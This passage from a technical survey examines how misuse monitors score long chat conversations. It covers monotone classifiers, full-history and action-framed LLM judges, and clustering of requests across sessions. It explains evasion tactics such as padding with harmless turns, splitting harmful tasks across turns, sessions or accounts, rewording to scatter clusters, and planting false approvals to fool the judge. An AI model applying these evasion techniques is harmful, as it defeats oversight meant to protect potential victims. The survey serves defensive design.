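Recall depended on how the message was divided, falling from 97.2% to 67.3% when each email was split into an upper and a lower half instead. A conversation is already divided into turns, which helps, but the attacker writes those turns and can mix harmless and suspicious text in the same one.

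Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate groups and keeping only the spam-like words. Good words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 75.7%, because the discarded words had carried information about which messages were legitimate.

Malware researchers later built this immunity into the classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) kept only features that an attacker can easily push towards "suspicious" but not back. For example, an attacker can easily make a program import functions it never uses, but can't easily remove the ones it needs. They then trained a classifier whose score can only rise with these features. On samples drawn from over a million programs, it detected an average of 61.9% of malware at about 1% false positives, against 74.6% for an ordinary classifier.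 They describe this drop of about 13 percentage points as the trade-off for security, but part of it must come from the features they removed, since the ordinary classifier kept them all.

A monotone classifier can still use evidence of innocence, as one of their features shows. A trusted company's digital signature lowers suspicion and is hard to forge, so the classifier treats its absence as a suspicious feature. In a chat service, a verified business customer's identity might deserve similar trust, but harmless turns don't, because they are easy to produce.

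*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to a program's execution log, where each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it. The log grows line by line, much as a conversation grows turn by turn. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every classifier that is robust against a given set of changes can be written as a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. A builder who wants complete immunity to padding therefore needs a monotone rule, whatever formula they use.

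In the most recent work, monotone rules still reduce detection performance substantially, though less than before. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotone detector for Android malware. For each of 200 learned signals, it takes the maximum over an app's features, then adds up these maximums with weights that can't be negative. None of five attacks that inserted harmless code ever got past it, including one by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 38.4, against 48.1 without the restriction on the weights.

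Taking the maximum was not enough by itself. Without the restriction on the weights, the best-informed attacker evaded the detector in 96.5% of cases, because added code could still raise signals that the detector treated as evidence that the code was harmless. Every step after the maximum therefore has to be monotone too.

Herzog and colleagues also let the detectors retrain every month while the attacker disguised every malicious app. The unrestricted version then fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the disguised apps out of the sample that analysts relabelled. The monotone version stayed at 38.4. It therefore scored about 2 to 8 points higher under attack, but nearly 10 points lower when nobody attacked. Which version is better depends on how much of the traffic comes from attackers who adapt.

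The reason for this loss also applies to chat, though the percentages don't. If an honest conversation contains the same suspicious turns as an attack, a monotone rule has to score it at least as high, no matter how clearly the user explains them in the other fifty turns. The protection may also be weaker in chat. Microsoft explains that an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade a monotone model. A chat user can often do that by rewording a request, while a malware author may have to rebuild the program.

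### Whether harmless turns deserve credit

Fading assumes that a harmless turn is evidence of an honest user. The more harmless turns attackers send, the weaker this evidence is. Suppose 1% of an honest user's turns and 50% of an attacker's register a hit. An attacker's turn is then 50 times as likely as an honest user's to register a hit, and about half as likely to be harmless. If the monitor multiplies these ratios across turns, about six harmless turns cancel one hit.

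If an attacker pads until only one turn in ten registers a hit, a hit is only ten times as likely to come from the attacker as from the honest user, and a harmless turn is only 1.1 times as likely to come from the honest user. It should therefore take 24 harmless turns to cancel a hit. A monitor built for the impatient attacker would lower this attacker's score too quickly, because the nine harmless turns between hits would more than cancel each hit. Some fading of the score is justified, but a builder should set its speed for the most patient attacker the monitor has to catch.

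The calculation concerns what the user intends and leaves out what the user has already obtained. In a decomposition attack, an answer from turn 3 is just as useful at turn 60, even if the turns in between were about recipes. There is therefore less reason to let old entries fade from a record of the sensitive pieces the model has supplied than from a guess about the user's motives.

A monitor may also need to stay strict after the user's messages start to look harmless, because a model that has started to comply with harmful requests may not return to safe behaviour right away. Salmani and Lewis (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request,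 and Llama Guard 4 labelled every message as safe or unsafe.

The first reply was safe in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and request. By the sixth reply the rate was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. Meanwhile, the simulated user's messages increasingly looked safe. For much of the conversation after the first 30 to 40 messages, about half or more of the user's messages received the safe label, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions stay in the context and influence later replies.

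But the simulated user never gave up the harmful goal, so a message with a safe label could still be a follow-up question about it. The experiment had no condition in which the user changed the subject, and it did not separate the effect of the history from the effect of length alone. It is therefore good evidence against clearing a score just because the latest messages look harmless, but it does not show whether thirty turns about recipes would restore the model's initial caution.

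### Limiting what padding can buy

One compromise is to cap how much harmless turns can lower the total score. Suppose a monitor adds up all suspicious scores and subtracts 0.1 for each harmless turn, up to 0.5 in total. In the running example, five harmless turns delay the alarm from the second suspicious turn to the third, and further padding doesn't delay it any longer. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) defines a similar guarantee for classifiers, under which changes to features that an attacker can easily manipulate lower a score by no more than a fixed amount. An attacker therefore can't evade a high-confidence detection by changing only those features.

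However, the cap does little for very long conversations. Once a user has earned the full credit, the rule behaves like a plain sum with a higher threshold. If accidental hits score 0.5 and occur in 1% of turns, the rule flags about 32% of honest 200-turn conversations, compared with 60% without any credit.

Another option is to run a fast and a slow counter side by side and raise the alarm if either fires. The fast counter could fire at three hits within ten turns, and the slow one at eight hits in the whole conversation. If each honest turn has a 1% chance of an accidental hit, the pair flags at most about 0.8% of honest 200-turn conversations, compared with 32% for a single counter that fires at three hits in the whole conversation. An attacker can register at most seven hits in a conversation without raising the alarm, however much padding they use.

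Small attacks still get through. If eight harmless turns separate the first two suspicious turns in the example from the last two, the fast counter never triggers, and four suspicious turns are too few to trigger the slow one. The slow counter also raises more false alarms as histories get longer, and would flag about 78% of honest histories of 1,000 turns. When it tracks an account, its count therefore has to fade too, but more slowly than the fast counter's.

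Incer and colleagues tested a comparable combination for malware, which flags a program if either the ordinary or the monotone classifier does. It caught 73% of malware at about 1% false positives, nearly as much as the ordinary classifier alone. By adding harmless features, an attacker could still get 17% of the malicious programs past it, but not the 56% that the monotone classifier caught. Since a false alarm from either classifier counts, they had to set a higher threshold for each than if it had worked alone.

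A score can also fade with calendar time, so that sending more messages doesn't make it fade faster. If a running sum halves every week, two suspicious turns of 0.5 one week apart add up to 0.75 and raise the alarm. With two weeks between suspicious turns, the total never exceeds 0.67. The four turns of the example then take six weeks instead of an afternoon, which will deter some attackers but not patient ones. Honest heavy users benefit little, because their score barely fades during a day in which they send 200 messages. The method only makes sense if the score persists after the conversation ends, so the service has to keep records about its users.

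The last compromise is to use a monotone rule that takes little computation to send conversations to a stronger judge instead of blocking them. If the three-hit count sends the judge 32% of honest users' 200-turn conversations and the judge wrongly confirms one in a hundred of these, users see false alarms in about 0.3% of their 200-turn conversations. The service needs more computation, though, because the judge has to process nearly a third of its longest conversations.

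Kramár and colleagues use this arrangement for single inputs related to cyberattacks. Their probe allows inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. The language model handled less than 10% of inputs. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. They report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

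Escalating to a judge can also reintroduce dilution. A judge that reads the whole conversation may let fifty innocent turns outweigh four suspicious ones, just as the unrestricted weights in Herzog and colleagues' detector let harmless code outweigh malicious code. Showing the judge only the highest-scoring turns prevents this, but it also hides the innocent explanation the judge is meant to look for. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge each suspicious turn with a few neighbouring turns, and to keep the hit count even if the judge clears the conversation, so that the next hit triggers another review.

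## Judging a conversation that mixes unrelated topics

A formula that combines per-turn scores can't detect whether the suspicious turns are related. Four turns that score 0.5 each add up to 2.0 whether they are steps in one fraud or unrelated lines of dialogue for a novel. A language model that reads the whole transcript can check whether each suspicious turn supplies something that a later one needs.

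It can also use evidence missing from the per-turn scores, which may be nearly all the evidence in a decomposition attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, each split into steps that look harmless. As a check, three guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) rated every step without seeing the rest of its task, and they labelled about 97% of the steps benign.

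Interleaving leaves all the steps in the transcript but can still mislead a model that reads them. The unrelated topics can draw the model's attention away from the steps, make their purpose look innocent and put them far apart.

### How unrelated topics mislead a model

Attention weights set how much each earlier word contributes to a language model's verdict. They add up to 1, so each added word leaves less weight for the others. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this effect by hiding one unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and testing 15 guard models on it. As the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the same space, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text rather than from length itself.

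In six models examined more closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Removing everything except that passage raised recall from 48% to 70%. Recall also varied widely between models. At the greatest length, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still caught 69% of the unsafe passages, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost none.

Unrelated topics also make more purposes plausible. Someone who asks how to word a notice from an IT department and how to send it to many people may be planning a phishing campaign, or may work in IT. If they also ask about a staff newsletter and a software update in the same conversation, the innocent explanation becomes more convincing.

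A monitor can respond to this ambiguity by having the assistant ask about the user's purpose. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained TrajSafe, a monitor that reads the whole history before each reply and can do this. It can also let the assistant answer normally, or have it limit the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. In training, the monitor earned full credit for restraint in a harmless conversation only if it never intervened. In a malicious conversation, it earned full credit for one or two interventions and less if it intervened more often.

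Guo and colleagues report that TrajSafe substantially reduced harm and rarely caused refusals of harmless requests. But their simulated attackers followed plans of about four steps, so this is weak evidence about long, mixed conversations. Attackers can also lie when asked about their purpose, although the monitor can still compare their answer with later requests.

Finally, mixing topics separates the steps of a task. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give an example from their tests at the University of Oxford. An AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, sends it at message 32 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68, with unrelated requests in between. A monitor that reads only the last ten messages never has the email and the theft in view together.

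### Reading the full history

The simplest design shows a language model the whole conversation after every message and asks how malicious the tasks are taken together. Pramod and colleagues compared this design with several others on transcripts of an agent that carries out a user's requests with simulated tools. Most of their monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 10 as the transcript grew, and a transcript counted as flagged once any rating reached the threshold. This is the maximum rule again, though harmless messages can still lower later ratings.

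The table shows results for two monitor models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B. AUC again measures how well the ratings separate attacks from harmless transcripts (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The recall figures use a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Half of the attack transcripts contain interleaved requests.

| Design | AUC, Gemma 4 | AUC, Qwen3.6 | Recall, Gemma 4 | Recall, Qwen3.6 |
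|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the assistant's current message | 0.904 | 0.923 | 78% | 81% |
| Reads the full history, judges all tasks together | 0.960 | 0.967 | 96% | 96% |
| Reads the full history, judges the latest action | 0.952 | 0.962 | 94% | 95% |
| Extracts quotes, then judges the quotes | 0.953 | 0.919 | 93% | 86% |

Access to the history raised recall by 14 to 18 percentage points in the two designs that judge it directly, but it doesn't help every model. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B caught 36% of attacks when it read only the last four turns. When it read full conversations and answered three questions about the user's intent, the possible harm and known attack tactics, a majority vote of its answers caught 37%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the length of the history.

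The guard also needs to take in the replies, not only the user's messages. Sheta and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 only the user's messages, and its AUC was 0.45 for three-message windows and 0.44 for the whole history, slightly worse than guessing. Llama Guard 4 reached 0.91 on the unmixed attacks in the Oxford benchmark, where its input also included the agent's replies and actions. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the gap fits the earlier finding that the harmful content of gradual attacks often appears in the replies.

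A monitor that judges all tasks together can also flag conversations in which the assistant does nothing wrong, because it reacts to the harmful content in them. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first concretely harmful step. On Gemma 4, the full-history monitor flagged 95% of them. It rated the refusal 9.3 out of 10 on average, apparently because a refusal that names the suspected fraud reads like confirmation of it.

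### Judging only the latest action

An action-framed monitor uses the same history as context but rates only what the assistant is doing now. On Gemma 4, this change lowered the AUC for decomposition attacks slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952, and the share of refusal transcripts that the monitor flagged fell from 95% to 47%. All the remaining flags came before the refusal.

The change made a much larger difference for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.985. Both the harmful and the harmless injection transcripts contained hidden instructions, so only the agent's response distinguished them.

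The same idea works in ordinary chat. *TRACE* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 that receives the full conversation but classifies only the last message. It is instructed to treat a message that looks benign on its own as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards harmful content.

Scoring each turn in context suits mixed conversations because the model doesn't have to find one purpose for a transcript about taxes, recipes and a fraud. It rates the recipe turn as a recipe turn and uses the history to interpret the suspicious ones. A builder can still feed the per-turn scores into a top-k sum or a count of hits, though neither is fully monotone when each score depends on the earlier turns.

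### Extracting the evidence first

Extract-then-judge monitors use two model calls. In the Oxford version, the first call reads the transcript and copies at least five quotes that bear on how suspicious the agent is. The second call judges the agent from only these quotes and the user's first message, which serves as the task description. This removes most of the unrelated text before the verdict, much as Chen and colleagues did when they deleted everything around the unsafe passage.

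On Gemma 4, the design did about as well as the other monitors with access to the history and was best at placing its first flag within the harmful part of the transcript. On Qwen3.6 it did worse, with a recall of 86%. The extractor still has to find the evidence in the mixed transcript, and the judge can't recover a step the extractor left out.

In a mixed conversation, the user's first message may concern a different topic from the harmful task, so the judge in this version would compare the quotes with the wrong purpose. This version also requires the extractor to pick at least five quotes, even from a harmless conversation. A builder could instead include the user's message that led to each quoted step and allow an empty list.

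### Splitting the transcript into threads

A monitor could also group the turns by topic and judge each group separately. Harmless turns on other topics would then not dilute the evidence of harm or separate the steps of a harmful request.

Existing tools for dividing conversations don't quite do this. *MemORAI* (2026) describes a memory system for chat assistants that prompts a language model to group successive messages on the same topic into segments. If a conversation alternates between a fraud and recipes, this splits the fraud across several short segments. A monitor would also have to link the segments on the same subject.

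Topic is an imperfect guide to purpose. Finding addresses, writing a notice and setting up a payment page are different topics but may belong to one fraud. A monitor that put them in three threads and scored each separately would split up the evidence, which helps the attacker. It is therefore safer to score the whole conversation and use thread scores as a supplement.

Nobody appears to have tested topic threading in a misuse monitor. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), summarised by Pramod and colleagues, in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Showing monitors more history did not stop the attack, but a monitor that tracked suspicious build-up from one submission to the next caught it. This suggests a monitor should record how suspicious steps connect, whatever their topics.

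### Learned attention over turns

Hu and colleagues trained a much smaller model to learn which turns matter. It works at two levels:

1. An encoder converts each message separately into a summary of 768 numbers. Neighbouring messages can't affect this summary.
2. A four-layer transformer compares the summaries to find patterns across the conversation. It can also look back at individual words in any message, and it learns how much weight to give each message.

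A final classification layer turns the result into the probability of an attack. Hu and colleagues trained the model on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. When they replaced the second level with a plain average of the message summaries, the model caught 75.6% of attacks and flagged 4.6% of harmless conversations. This is another form of the dilution problem with averages, which learned weights reduced considerably.

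The trained model had an advantage over Claude in the comparison because it was trained on examples of the same attack strategies. The researchers, who work for the security company Zscaler, also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks.

The results are only indirect evidence about interleaving. The test set included 729 harmless conversations with one hostile turn inserted, and 94 multi-step attacks with harmless turns in between, but Hu and colleagues don't report recall for either group. Their model also keeps only the latest 24 messages, so enough unrelated turns will push the early steps out. The trained model is not a monotone rule either, so adding harmless turns could lower its score.

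*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes a similar design that accepts up to 64 turns of 8,192 tokens each. It also gives each turn its own score, which shows a reviewer where the model found the evidence. This is especially useful in a mixed conversation, where the reviewer can check whether the highest-scoring turns belong to one task.

### The Oxford interleaving test

Pramod and colleagues tested interleaving on 582 harmful tasks. They inserted one request from a harmless task, with a probability of 0.5, into each gap between consecutive harmful requests. The typical task has seven requests and six gaps, so it received three insertions on average. The mean transcript length rose from 30 to 42 messages.

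The effect was small. On Gemma 4, the AUC of the prompted monitors changed by at most 0.012 and recall fell by 0.01 to 0.05. On Qwen3.6, recall fell by 0.02 to 0.05.

Part of this loss probably has a cause other than confusion between topics. The published totals imply that recall on Gemma 4 fell from 81% to about 76% for the monitor that reads only the current message, even though it never sees the unrelated requests elsewhere in the transcript. The full-history monitor's recall fell slightly less, from 97.5% to about 94%. Pramod and colleagues had a model write new replies for the agent throughout the mixed version, so differences in the replies may explain some of the decline.

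The result is encouraging for light mixing, but the test used only three harmless requests to seven harmful ones, and the insertions were random and fixed in advance. A determined attacker who noticed a block could add far more harmless requests or choose topics that make the harmful steps look innocent. Some insertions also didn't change the subject. In 94 transcripts, two neighbouring user messages were nearly identical because the harmless task began with the same kind of research as the harmful one.

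The harmless transcripts used for comparison didn't mix topics, so the test can't show how often honest users who change topics would trigger the monitor. They were also shorter than the attack transcripts, averaging only 28 messages. This may have hidden some of the damage, because a longer transcript gives the monitor more chances to produce one high rating.

A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for automatic blocking, because it would stop 100,000 of every million harmless conversations. For five of the six combinations of main design and attack type on Gemma 4, no usable threshold could lower the rate to 2%, because more than 2% of the harmless transcripts already had the highest score.

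### Heavier mixing and longer transcripts

Chen and colleagues tested much heavier dilution, using real chats from WildChat as filler. The average recall of six guard models fell from 69% at about 250 words to 30% at 8,000 words and 27% at 32,000. A 50-turn conversation with 500 tokens per turn has very roughly 19,000 words, which is in the range where these guards missed about seven in ten unsafe passages.

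The passages in this test were unsafe on their own. Each fragment of a decomposed task contains less evidence of harm, and a monitor has to find several of them. However, developers train guard models mostly on short texts, so a strong general-purpose model may handle long ones better.

A model that does well on short conversations may fail on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the transcript contained no information that could separate the two classes, accuracy stayed near chance (about 50%) at every length, as expected. In a condition designed to supply that information, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones. Builders should therefore test their chosen model on conversations as long as the service allows.

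Chen and colleagues also tried cutting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole text if the guard flagged any piece. They applied this only where it had helped on development data. With real chats as filler, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 47 to 71. But false alarms add up, as they do with checks on single requests. If a guard had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each piece, independently of the others, it would flag 47% of harmless texts that yield 64 pieces.

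Cutting up the conversation also separates the steps of a decomposed task, so the guard again judges each fragment on its own. It is a good way to find one overtly harmful passage in a long conversation, but it can't replace a monitor that reads the steps together.

### What re-reading costs

A monitor that reads the full history after every turn processes the first turn again and again. With 50 turns of 500 tokens, it reads 500 tokens after the first turn, 1,000 after the second and 25,000 after the last:

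500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 500 × 1,275 = 637,500 tokens

Reading each turn once takes 25,000 tokens, about a twenty-fifth as many as re-reading does. The gap widens as the conversation gets longer. At 100 turns, re-reading takes 2,525,000 tokens, so an attacker who doubles a conversation's length with padding roughly quadruples the tokens needed to monitor it.

Caching avoids most of this. The service stores the model's intermediate results for text already processed, so each new check needs fresh processing only for the latest turn. In the example, 25,000 tokens are fresh and 612,500 come from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the total cost equals that of 86,250 fresh tokens, a saving of 86%. When Pramod and colleagues used a language model to label 229 of their transcripts, about 88% of its input tokens came from a cache, though this was a labelling job,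 not live monitoring.

Reusing stored results requires the start of the input to stay the same, so the monitor's fixed instructions should come first, then the transcript, and the question last. The monitor loses this saving if it drops old turns or rearranges the transcript into threads, or if the user returns after the stored results have expired.

Hu and colleagues' design can also save computation because a service can store the encoded messages and encode only the new one. Even without storage, encoding messages separately takes less computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens take about 37.7 million comparisons per layer as one text, but only about 1.6 million when encoded separately. The second level adds some computation, but far less than processing the joined text would take.

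Using a smaller model also saves money. In the Oxford tests without interleaving, a full-history monitor based on Qwen3.5 2B had an AUC of 0.941 and recall of 88%, compared with 0.963 and 97% for the 27B version. Longer reasoning added cost for little or no gain. Pramod and colleagues tried four prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. On Gemma 4, the reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80 and raised AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output by 38 to 113, and AUC fell slightly.

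Selective escalation also reduces compute, because a lightweight scorer calls the more compute-intensive monitor only when needed. If it calls the monitor at turns 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the five full readings take 75,000 tokens. The scorer uses another 25,000, so the total is 100,000 tokens, 84% less than reading everything at every turn.

But the expensive monitor then runs only when the scorer triggers it, and decomposition attacks are designed to get past that scorer. If the scorer labels 97% of harmful steps benign and its errors are independent, a seven-step attack has an 81% chance of never triggering a full reading. Lowering the trigger level helps but leads to more full readings.

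A fixed schedule avoids this dependence. Reading the full history at every tenth turn takes 75,000 tokens whatever the scores are, or the equivalent of 30,000 if the cache lasts from one reading to the next. An attack can run for nine turns before the next reading, so the schedule suits later review better than immediate blocking. Suspicious scores should still trigger extra readings. The monitor should also read each conversation once after it ends, because a user who always leaves after nine turns would otherwise never reach a scheduled reading.

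## Connecting evidence across separate sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads only one conversation has no evidence from earlier ones when the user opens a new one. To counter this context reset, the service has to store earlier requests and work out which are related to the current one. This is easy within an account, because every request carries the same account name. Across accounts, the monitor has little besides the text to link requests, and it has to find a few related ones among those of thousands of other users.

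### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more detail on the operation mentioned earlier, in which attackers used Claude's coding agent against about thirty targets and succeeded in a handful of cases. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' program kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so they did not have to reveal the purpose to any single instance of Claude.

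Brown and colleagues cite this as a case where the provider found misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic is less specific, saying that it detected the attack because it was sustained, then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. Joining evidence may therefore have served mainly to map the campaign after something else had led to its detection. The operation was also more conspicuous than a patient attacker's would be, with thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

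Anthropic said at the time that it was working on new ways to detect distributed attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same operating model has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests presumably appeared under the victim's account, where a per-account score would have mixed them with the victim's own legitimate requests.

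### How much gets through in fragments

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse the pieces of a harmful task. They had a language model split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions, and they put each question to eight other models, always in a fresh session. About 90% of the 24,000 answers contained no refusal. Another 7% were partial refusals, which declined but still gave some useful information. GPT-5.2 refused partially in 19% of its answers and fully in 2%. A monitor that counts partial refusals as full ones will underestimate what the user has already obtained.

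*Magnet* (2026) compared three ways of delivering the same requests to AI agents: in a single turn, over several turns of one conversation, and in separate sessions. Among the attacks that failed, refusals were most common in the single turn and least common in separate sessions. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since splitting the task gave attackers no meaningful advantage against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Where it does hold, the model's refusals protect least when requests are spread across separate sessions, which a monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't connect either.

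Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark tested whether the fragments help an attacker. It has fifty multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak open models answer no better than by guessing. GPT-5 gave the correct answer in 1.3% of cases when asked directly. A weak model split the questions, sent the pieces to GPT-5 and combined the replies. It got 50.6% right, using knowledge from GPT-5, which never saw the original questions.

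### A memory for each account

Brown and colleagues concluded that a defender has to judge users instead of single requests, and they tried two kinds of memory. The first, a rolling window over a user's latest queries, worked when about half the queries were harmful but failed when a larger share were benign. The second, a buffer, holds the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history. After each new query, a language model reads the buffer from the most suspicious entry down and labels the user harmful or benign. The service refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful.

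On simulated histories of 10 to 400 queries, the buffer raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller fine-tuned guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer helps most when the judge can reason about what the entries have in common.

Dilution still raised false alarms considerably, even though the buffer never drops an entry because of its age. Real harmless queries sometimes score high and take up places in the buffer, unlike those in the running example, which score 0. The guard model that scored the queries had an AUC of 0.76 on single fragments. If the scores of fragments and harmless queries follow bell curves of equal width, the average fragment scores one standard deviation above the average harmless query. The top 30 would then contain about 18 fragments if 20 fragments were mixed with 20 harmless queries, but only about six if they were mixed with 380.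 The sum of the top 30 scores still can't fall, but the judge reads the texts, and four fifths of them are now harmless.

Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts to escape the buffer may itself make an attacker look unusual, but their next monitor no longer relied on attackers keeping one account.

### Clustering the requests of all users

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups similar requests, whoever sent them, and accumulates evidence for each group. It handles a new request in six steps:

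1. A standard monitor, here GPT-4.1 mini with a safety prompt, reads the request in its own context and scores it from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the context into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
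4. The cluster stores the request and its score in a buffer, which drops duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. The monitor calls a second language model, the cross-context judge, in two situations. Either the request looks suspicious by itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions. For the latter, the cluster's k highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, and k earlier entries must each exceed a minimum.
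6. The judge reads the request next to the cluster's most suspicious entries, each marked with its session, and allows or refuses it.

Most requests stop after step 4, which keeps computation low. Suppose the service has stored 100,000 transcripts in 2,000 clusters. A new request then needs 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, while regrouping all the transcripts from scratch would require comparing about five billion pairs. In the tests, about 99% of requests took barely longer than with the standard monitor alone.

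If the four suspicious turns in the running example come from four new accounts, each account's score stops at 0.5. But if all four requests join one cluster, the two highest scores add up to 1.0 when the second request arrives. Padding can't reduce this sum, and harmless requests about other subjects mostly end up in other clusters.

However, accidental hits from unrelated users add up in the same way. If a cluster on a popular subject receives 1,000 harmless requests and 1% of them score 0.5, it collects about ten hits, more than the four in the attack. With enough traffic, every popular cluster will cross any fixed threshold, just as a count that never fades eventually flags every regular customer. The cluster's total is therefore useful only for deciding when to call the judge, which is mainly responsible for telling attackers from unrelated users.

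The judge is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one. This is suited to catching attackers who spread their work across sessions, but a class of students doing the same security exercise would produce a similar pattern. The judge is also instructed to allow educational and defensive work, though the instructions include a caveat that the test policy may block too much of it.

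### How well clustering worked

Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model supervises a hacking exercise and delegates disguised pieces of it to GPT-5.2 agents in fresh contexts. The supervisor solved none of the ten exercises alone but 37% to 40% with its agents. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor detected these attacks only a fifth as often as attacks that split the task within one context.

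The researchers then hid the attacks among ten or a hundred times as many harmless conversations, mostly recordings of coding and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. Both monitors used the same language model.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
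| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the most useful for a builder with a fixed recall target, because they show that clustering cut false alarms by about half. Clustering also stopped attacks earlier. At the 85% setting, 99% of campaigns had taken at most 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns.

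Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. This is hard to confirm from the table because the rows for the two traffic levels use different false positive rates, but recall fell for both monitors. As with Corll's monitor, a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. In one example, 272 attack conversations were hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals of harmless users. The standard monitor has this problem too, so clustering isn't the cause, but the number of false alarms is a good reason to send most of these verdicts to a reviewer instead of blocking automatically.

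The test's recordings of coding agents contain few defensive security engineers. Their requests would land in the same clusters as the attacks, so the false positive rate for these users could be much higher. The test also did not cover interleaved topics, because the attack gave each agent a single task in a fresh context. The monitor embeds the whole current context, so a conversation that alternates between recipes and an intrusion might match neither subject well. Embedding the latest request with only a few related turns would probably help, but the monitor would then have to identify which turns are related.

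### What two months of attacks revealed

The six-person red team with full view of this monitor made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs and found two weaknesses.

First, superficial rewording could send related fragments to neighbouring clusters, so no cluster gathered enough evidence in time. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous material stayed in a cluster's memory and kept causing false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious entries. The first repair works against the second, because searching more clusters brings in more of the attacker's fragments but also more of other users' ambiguous requests.

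The exercise also showed that clustering helps against ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. An attacker looking for a prompt that works tries many variants, which resemble each other even when the user ID changes. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related text built up in other sessions. Related text within the same conversation also helped, but the effect levelled off after a few thousand tokens. Opening a new account after every failure is therefore less useful to an attacker when the service keeps a record of failed attempts by subject.

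This advantage depends on the attacker practising against the monitored service. Someone who develops a method on an open model or another company's service will have few failed attempts on record at the monitored one.

Some red-teamers attacked the judge itself by planting false approvals and classifier results in the transcripts it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation. The 18% it missed are a concern for anyone adding a cross-context judge, because the judge reads text that attackers wrote and one successful manipulation could clear a whole cluster. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

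### Matching by purpose instead of wording

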